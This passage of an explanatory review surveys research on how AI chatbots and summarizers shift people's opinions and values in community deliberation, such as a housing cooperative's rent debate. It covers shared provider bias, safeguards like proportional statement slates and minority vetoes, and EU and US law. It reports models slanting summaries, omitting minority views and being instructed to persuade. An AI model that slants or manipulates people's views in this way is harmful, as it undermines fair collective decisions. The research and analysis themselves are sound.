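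These figures measure how well a model argues for an assigned position, not which position it would favor by default. They matter for a deployer who wants to influence people, since the same biased instruction would have more effect with one company's model than with another's. The effect also depends on how the instruction is worded. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information reduced its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, a larger change than any gap between companies in the table. The same instruction made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive.

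### A temporary shift toward personal concerns

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured the priorities behind such opinions, which relate more closely to value drift. They asked 200 American adults to give written advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a person must choose between a better job in another city and staying with a partner who likes the city they live in. After writing each piece of advice, participants rated how much they resembled people who value things like success, freedom, tradition or helping others.

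The researchers used these ratings to calculate a personal-focus score. They averaged the ratings for ambition and independence, then subtracted the average for tradition, security and concern for others. They also corrected for some people's tendency to rate everything highly. A score of zero means equal weight on both groups of values.

Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think but not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed text that combined considerations written by the same three models.

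Personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini compared with the control group, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for ambition and success. Concern for others became less important relative to personal success, although people didn't report caring much less about others.

By the third dilemma, the three AI groups no longer differed clearly from the control group. They had moved back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group had drifted upward by 0.11, so about a third of the convergence came from the control group. The people who had talked to an AI were not fully back where they started. But the extra shift associated with the conversation had nearly vanished within one session, which is evidence of a temporary influence, not value drift. That influence could still matter if the cooperative's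 members talked to a chatbot just before voting.

In the paper's direct comparison, the largest gap between two providers was 0.145 points. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of 0.372 points or more, about as large as the shifts in people's views. It provides reasonable evidence that each of the three models shifted people's views, but little evidence that the shifts were the same size.

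All three results also depend on the same control group of 50 people. If those people happened to move less than usual toward personal concerns, all three models would seem to have an effect. But the AI groups' scores rose after the conversations and later fell, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Rahman and colleagues relate the shift to earlier findings that language models tend to express the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies. But people in the AI groups also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma and had to have a conversation. Talking through someone's career or family problem might make people think more about personal success even if their partner were human. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but this didn't explain whose values shifted.

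### Why different leanings might have similar effects

Researchers often measure a model's leanings from essays or descriptions it writes by itself. In a conversation, the user chooses many of the questions, and the model adapts to the user's answers. Two models that would write different essays about a wealth tax may both respond to "Would it raise much money?" with the same estimates and caveats. If people mostly respond to facts and arguments that every model can provide, their views will end up similar whichever model they use. That would also help explain why their views moved in the same direction as those of people in deliberative polls, who learned about the same proposals from briefings and experts.

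*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models' political leanings don't automatically carry over to users. The researchers compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters and found wide differences. Many models that looked moderate overall took strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others. Yet people who discussed a policy with a model that hadn't been told to take a side did not detectably move toward its measured position. The estimate ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful. Telling a model to argue for one side moved people by more than 10 percentage points compared with these ordinary conversations.

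This result is compatible with DeliberationBench, in which ordinary conversations did change views, because the experiments measured different outcomes. Aldahoul and colleagues measured movement toward the model's own position. Someone can learn from a conversation and move in another direction, or become more confident in a view that differs from the model's.

People's impressions of a model are a poor guide to how it influences their views. In DeliberationBench, participants rated DeepSeek highly for being accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities, but the researchers found no matching difference in influence. A cooperative therefore could not learn which chatbot had changed its members' minds by asking which one they found most convincing.

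### A bias that every provider shares

Similar effects are also what one would expect if all the models pushed people the same way. The change in people's views after talking to company j's model can be divided into three parts:

change = T + C + Pⱼ

T is the effect of thinking the topic through with any fair and well-informed partner. C is an additional push that all the companies' models share, and Pⱼ is the part specific to company j. Subtracting one company's result from another's cancels C, which is the same for both, and leaves only P₁ − P₂.

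Suppose fair discussion would raise the cooperative's support for income-based rent from 50 to 52 percent. Every AI model adds another 6 points, and one company's model adds 1 more, so support ends at 58 percent with one model and 59 with the other. Researchers comparing the two would find a difference of one point and might conclude that the choice of AI hardly matters. That would be true of the choice between the two companies, but either model would have raised support at least 6 points more than fair discussion.

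This possibility is realistic because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and often lean the same way when they edit posts. The three-company comparison of facilitators in the charity experiment had the same limitation. A control group that talks about travel doesn't solve the problem either. With one, researchers can measure the total change, T + C + Pⱼ, but not how much of it a fair partner would also have caused.

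In the experiment on values, the control group read text from the same three models, which was a sensible way to isolate the effect of conversation. But if the models' writing itself favored personal concerns, that bias would affect both groups and partly cancel out, so the measured shift could be smaller than the models' full influence.

Deliberative polls offer an outside estimate of T because their participants learn from briefings, experts and each other instead of a chatbot. This is DeliberationBench's main advantage over simply comparing companies. But the test of association can miss an equal shift across all proposals. If polls changed support for three proposals by −0.3, 0 and +0.3 points, and AI conversations changed it by +0.2, +0.5 and +0.8, the correlation would be perfect. Yet the change in support for every proposal would be half a point higher with AI than with the polls,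 and the first proposal would gain support instead of losing it. Comparing the sizes of the changes for each proposal would reveal this.

A push shared by all six models could even bring their results closer to those of the polls. For example, if the polls moved people toward renewable energy and all six models favored it, the results would agree whether the models had explained the issue well or presented only one side. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that models might move people in the "right" direction for the wrong reasons.

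The most direct test for a bias shared by the AI providers would add people to the same experiment who either discuss the same proposals with a trained human or read a balanced briefing written without AI. If the views of all the AI groups ended up on the same side of the human-led group's views, that would be evidence of a shared bias, provided the human discussion was itself fair.

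## Safeguards that have been tested or proposed

Communities that already rely on AI need safeguards before researchers find out whether all providers share a bias. They can change how they choose the AI's output, have people check it before anyone relies on it, or place demands on the company that supplies the model. Researchers have had mixed results with summarizing each speech separately, prompting people to reflect before a discussion, and warning users about bias. The table lists other measures.

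| Safeguard | Where it acts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Several statements that represent the group proportionally | Choosing the output | Tested on people, who rated how well the statements represented them |
| One statement that no large minority strongly opposes | Choosing the output | Tested only on outputs, with simulated members |
| Links from each claim to the original comments | Checking the output | Proposed |
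| Members' corrections before use | Checking the output | Tested on people for group statements, proposed for summaries |
| Recorded testimony beside the result | Checking the output | Tested on people whose side always lost |
| Several providers' models side by side | Governing the supplier | Proposed, though audits of outputs show its limits |
| Legal duties | Governing the supplier | Partly in force, with unknown effects on this kind of bias |

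### Five statements for 100 members

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single summary with a slate, a short list of statements that can contradict each other. If n members choose k statements, any n/k members who share a view have a claim to one of the statements. In a housing cooperative with 100 members and five statements, a group needs 20 members to have that claim.

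Suppose 45 members want income-based rent, 35 want to keep the floor-area rule, and 20 want to keep it but add a hardship fund. If everyone ticked the statements they agreed with and the five most popular won, five versions of income-based rent could fill the slate with 45 votes each. The method of Fish and colleagues fills one place at a time:

1. A language model looks for the statement that 20 of the remaining members would rate as highly as possible, judging by the least satisfied of the 20.
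2. The model predicts every remaining member's rating of that statement. The 20 with the highest ratings count as represented and leave the pool.
3. The process repeats until the slate has five statements.

In the cooperative, two statements would represent 40 of the members who want income-based rent, one would represent 20 of those who want the old rule, and one would represent the 20 who want the fund. The fifth has to suit the remaining 5 members who want income-based rent and the remaining 15 who want the old rule, so it would probably be a compromise.

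Fish and colleagues call the condition balanced justified representation. Each statement is assigned to 20 members. For example, the slate fails if at least 20 members all rate their assigned statements below 5 but would all rate the same alternative statement 5 or higher. This protection is limited. If a group has exactly 20 members, satisfying one of them is enough to meet the condition, because the remaining 19 fall short of the required 20.

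A follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also called *Generative Social Choice*, helps smaller groups by giving each member an equal share of the slate's words. With 100 members and a 100-word slate, each member has a claim to one word, so twelve supporters of the hardship fund could claim a 12-word statement: "Keep the floor-area rule and add a fund for members in hardship."

Fish and colleagues tried the original method on people in August 2024. They collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion, produced five statements, and asked another 100 people to rate them. They then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the ratings were as high as possible. 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For five statements that GPT-4o wrote directly from the same answers, without the selection method, the figure was 78, so most of the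 success didn't depend on the method. The method may have helped people with less common views, since only one person felt less than "well" represented, compared with three for the statements written without it.

The trial measured whether people felt represented, not whether the statements influenced them. A slate of statements might shift readers' opinions less than a single summary because it shows them several positions, but Fish and colleagues didn't test this.

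Boehmer and colleagues tested only the outputs of their version. For 41 participants in Bowling Green's consultation, they estimated an average satisfaction of 3.54 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.06 for the best of the simpler methods. GPT-4o both wrote the statements and estimated how satisfied participants would be with them, so the participants themselves might rate them differently.

### When the model never writes a view

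The guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones nobody has thought of, but it assumes that the model always finds the best one and predicts ratings perfectly. If the model never writes a statement about the hardship fund, the fund's supporters get a statement about something else, and nothing on the slate shows that their view is missing.

Boehmer and colleagues calculated how much protection remains when the model is imperfect. If its statements always attract at least half as many supporters as the best possible statement would, a group has to be twice as large to be guaranteed a place. In the cooperative, that means 40 members, so the fund's 20 supporters are no longer guaranteed one. Errors in predicting ratings weaken the guarantee further. Errors of up to one point can leave members with a statement two points worse than the one they could have claimed. In tests by Fish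 and colleagues, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

Models sometimes miss people's real views. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) tested whether models could predict a particular person's position. When Gemini Flash wrote several answers and kept the one most consistent with the rest, the person's real position was among its answers only 34 percent of the time. Asking for more varied answers raised this to 73 percent, but the model then picked the right one in only 35 percent of those cases. With either method, its final answer was right about a quarter of the time. Predicting one person's position differs from writing a statement for 20 people, but even the more varied answers missed more than a quarter of the real positions.

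*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that models are weak at predicting preferences on contested topics, where generative social choice would be most valuable. Fish and colleagues got more encouraging results on one such topic, abortion. When two ratings differed, GPT-4o predicted which was higher 87 percent of the time. But their participants had typically spent 26 minutes writing about their views and had also rated example statements. A cooperative with only three-line comments from its members, and nothing from 36 of them, would give the model much less to work with.

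For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". Members would vote on statements written by other members as well as on the AI's slate, and adopt the slate only if no member's statement revealed a group whose views were missing from it. This would catch the omission of the hardship fund if one of its supporters had written it down and the others voted for it, but it would miss a view that neither the model nor any member had put into words.

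A cooperative could also skip the rewriting and select from the members' own comments. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies a similar rule to online discussions, so that every large enough group that approves of the same comment gets at least one comment near the top. Using the original comments prevents the AI from turning a member's condition into a request, but it can't produce a compromise that no member has suggested. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that a balanced selection can also contain several comments that make the same point, which wastes space on a short list.

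### Letting minorities strike out a statement

To choose a single statement for a group, the Habermas Machine uses a voting rule that lets a slim majority override everyone else. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each minority veto power in proportion to its size. A subgroup can block a statement if its share of the members, plus the share of candidate statements that everyone in the subgroup prefers to it, exceeds 100 percent. For example, 30 percent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer the same 71 percent of the candidates to it.

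The procedure is simple enough to run on paper. The model writes several candidate statements, and a randomly chosen member strikes out the one they like least. Another randomly chosen member does the same, and so on until one is left.

Chooi and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated people played by GPT-5 mini. They scored each method by how far, in percentage points, the most dissatisfied group exceeded the veto threshold, so lower scores mean better common ground. On abortion, the veto procedure scored 0.1, a statement that a GPT model wrote after reading 20 candidate statements scored 0.6, and the Habermas Machine's voting rule scored 1.1. When all the simulated people were conservatives, the veto procedure still scored 0.1, but the model's statement scored 23.1, worse than the 17.5 for choosing a candidate at random. The model's statements also got worse on the other five topics,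 though by much less.

This suggests that a model's idea of common ground may suit the general population better than it suits a community that leans one way. The evidence is tentative, because real conservatives may be less uniform than the ones GPT-5 mini simulated.

The veto also depends on which candidates the model writes. Suppose half of the cooperative's members want income-based rent and half want the old floor-area rule. If the model writes 90 candidates for income-based rent and 10 for the floor-area rule, the first half can block every floor-area statement, because 50% of members plus 90% of candidates exceeds 100%. The other half can't block anything, because 50% plus 10% is only 60%. If the model writes 10 and 90 instead, the positions reverse. In an evenly divided group, a provider whose model writes more candidates for one side could therefore decide the outcome, even though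 every member has the same veto power. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that members need to find the mix of candidates broadly acceptable. One of their solutions is to generate each candidate from the perspective of a randomly chosen member.

### Tracing and correcting a summary

In an article for Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck calls for summaries that people can trace to the underlying evidence and that the people they describe can contest. Zaghouani's more detailed proposal would link each phrase of an AI-written statement to the contributions that support it. Each statement would also include at least one minority criticism and a line naming unresolved conflicts.

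In the cooperative, a link would let a reader see that the member whom the summary presents as supporting income-based rent had set a condition about pay slips. But links only help with what the summary includes, and it leaves out the hardship fund. To find omissions, the committee would also need a list of the comments that no sentence in the summary cites.

Software that adds the links could also make mistakes. To check whether a statement covers the main groups of opinions, Zaghouani's design measures how similar the statement's clauses are in meaning to the members' contributions. Such measures can miss the difference between supporting and opposing a proposal, so a statement that reversed a group's position might pass the check. A person therefore still has to read some of the linked comments.

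Members could also correct the summary before the committee uses it. The best evidence for this safeguard comes from the Habermas Machine, whose participants preferred statements that took their criticisms into account. The system in *AI and Collective Decisions* predicted each person's support for a policy and let them object if the prediction was wrong. The predictions were 82 percent accurate on average, which left many errors to correct, but the researchers didn't measure what difference the corrections made.

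Corrections can introduce bias if one side is more likely to make them. Suppose the summary misreports ten supporters as opponents and ten opponents as supporters, so the errors cancel out in the count. If eight of the supporters correct it and only two of the opponents do, the corrected count overstates support by six people. The committee could reduce this bias by asking a random sample of members to check how the summary represents them, and following up with those who don't reply.

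Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a group has no single will for a computer to discover, so AI summaries should guide people but never bind them. Keeping summaries advisory would stop the cooperative's committee from adopting a rule based on the 60 percent estimate alone, but the estimate could still influence how members vote.

### Hearing the people behind a result

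Besides checking the AI's work, a community can show people more of what went into a decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* examined whether this increases losers' consent, political scientists' term for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision. The 181 participants, all US residents, voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and learned each time that the decision had gone against them.

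About half of the participants had earlier spoken with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and views. Separately, about half saw a chart of other participants arranged by their predicted support for the proposal. They had to open the profiles of three people with low, medium and high support, where they could read transcripts and hear recordings of them describing their experiences.

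Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the chart and testimony trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it (by 0.34), but that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Their support for the policies didn't measurably change (0.10, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.28), though the experiment can't exclude an opinion shift as large as the one that one-sided search summaries produced.

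The benefit was much smaller for people who had given an interview, whose trust rose by only an estimated 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more negatively to losing. Members of a cooperative who have spent two weeks arguing about their rent are probably more like this group than like newcomers. The comparison groups also saw little besides the decision, so it isn't clear whether the recordings, the transcripts or the chart made the difference.

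A more serious limitation is that the researchers staged the results. They selected profiles so that supporters and opponents of a proposal each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. The testimony was real, but it increased trust in outcomes that did not come from an honest count. Some participants suspected that the percentages were fake, and hearing their own recording reassured one of them. Testimony that helps people accept a fair decision could also help them accept an unfair one, so a community would still need a separate check on the count.

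### Comparing several providers' models

A committee could give the same comments and instructions to models from several companies and look for disagreements. This would catch problems that only some models have. In the audit of parliamentary summaries, GPT-5 covered speakers in the middle of a debate much better than Claude Sonnet 4 did, so comparing their summaries would probably have revealed some of the missing speakers.

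Comparing the results of several models can't catch a bias that all the models share. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families mostly shifted posts in the same directions. Suppose 55 percent of the cooperative's comments favor income-based rent, and three models report 61, 62 and 68 percent. The committee would discard 68 as an outlier and settle on about 62. That is still seven points too high, and the agreement between the remaining two models would make the committee more confident in it. Adding models would not help much with omissions either, since all 18 summarizers in the DeliberationBank tests underrepresented unusual opinions by similar amounts.

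To catch a bias that the models share, the committee needs a comparison that doesn't depend on them. In a large consultation, people could classify 100 randomly chosen comments without seeing the models' labels. They might find seven opposing comments that the models had counted as supportive, and no errors in the other direction. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

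### What the law requires

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that this kind of influence is legal under European Union law. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, although they describe it as not yet in force. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, already applies in full. The last column of the table summarizes their argument.

| Provision | Starting date | What it requires | Why it may not cover biased summaries |
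|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models document their testing and inform developers about the models' limitations | It's unclear whether they must test for directional bias or disclose it |
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Providers of the most powerful models assess and reduce systemic risks | A bias in users' texts probably doesn't count as a systemic risk |
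| AI Act, Article 50(4) | August 2026 | Deployers label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| AI Act, Annex III | August 2026 in the original Act; in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | Systems intended to influence votes meet strict rules for high-risk AI | Summarizing and editing tools have a different intended purpose |
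| DSA, Article 34 | August 2023 for the first very large platforms | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess systemic risks | Courts might not treat a biased but truthful text as a systemic risk |

The argument is most convincing for small communities. A cooperative's message board or a DAO's forum will never reach the 45 million users at which the DSA's duties for very large platforms apply. The AI Act's duties for providers cover the model such a community uses, but they don't clearly require anyone to check whether the model's summaries are balanced.

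Article 34 of the Digital Services Act covers negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and it doesn't limit these to false or illegal content, so a regulator could ask a large platform to assess whether its AI consistently favors one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that such effects are possible but think researchers must first establish that the bias causes them. They suggest that this evidence might also make the AI Act apply. That seems less likely for Annex III, which depends on a system's intended use, so proof of an unintended effect on votes might not be enough.

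Another possible safeguard is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause significant harm. But a slant that nobody intended or noticed would be hard to fit into any of these categories.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU will enforce its rules against large technology companies. But the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Outside audits depend on that access, so enforcing the access rules could help expose biased AI features even if the bias remains legal.

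In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, providers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

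The order applies to federal purchases, so it affects a cooperative only if a provider changes the model it sells to everyone. Because it focuses on intention, it leaves out biases that a model picks up accidentally in training. It also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, which is a political judgment about what neutrality excludes.

The order allows providers to show compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Disclosure makes audits easier but doesn't replace them. X had already published its instructions for Grok's explanations of posts, but Tsirtsis and colleagues still needed an experiment to find which sentence caused the pro-life slant.
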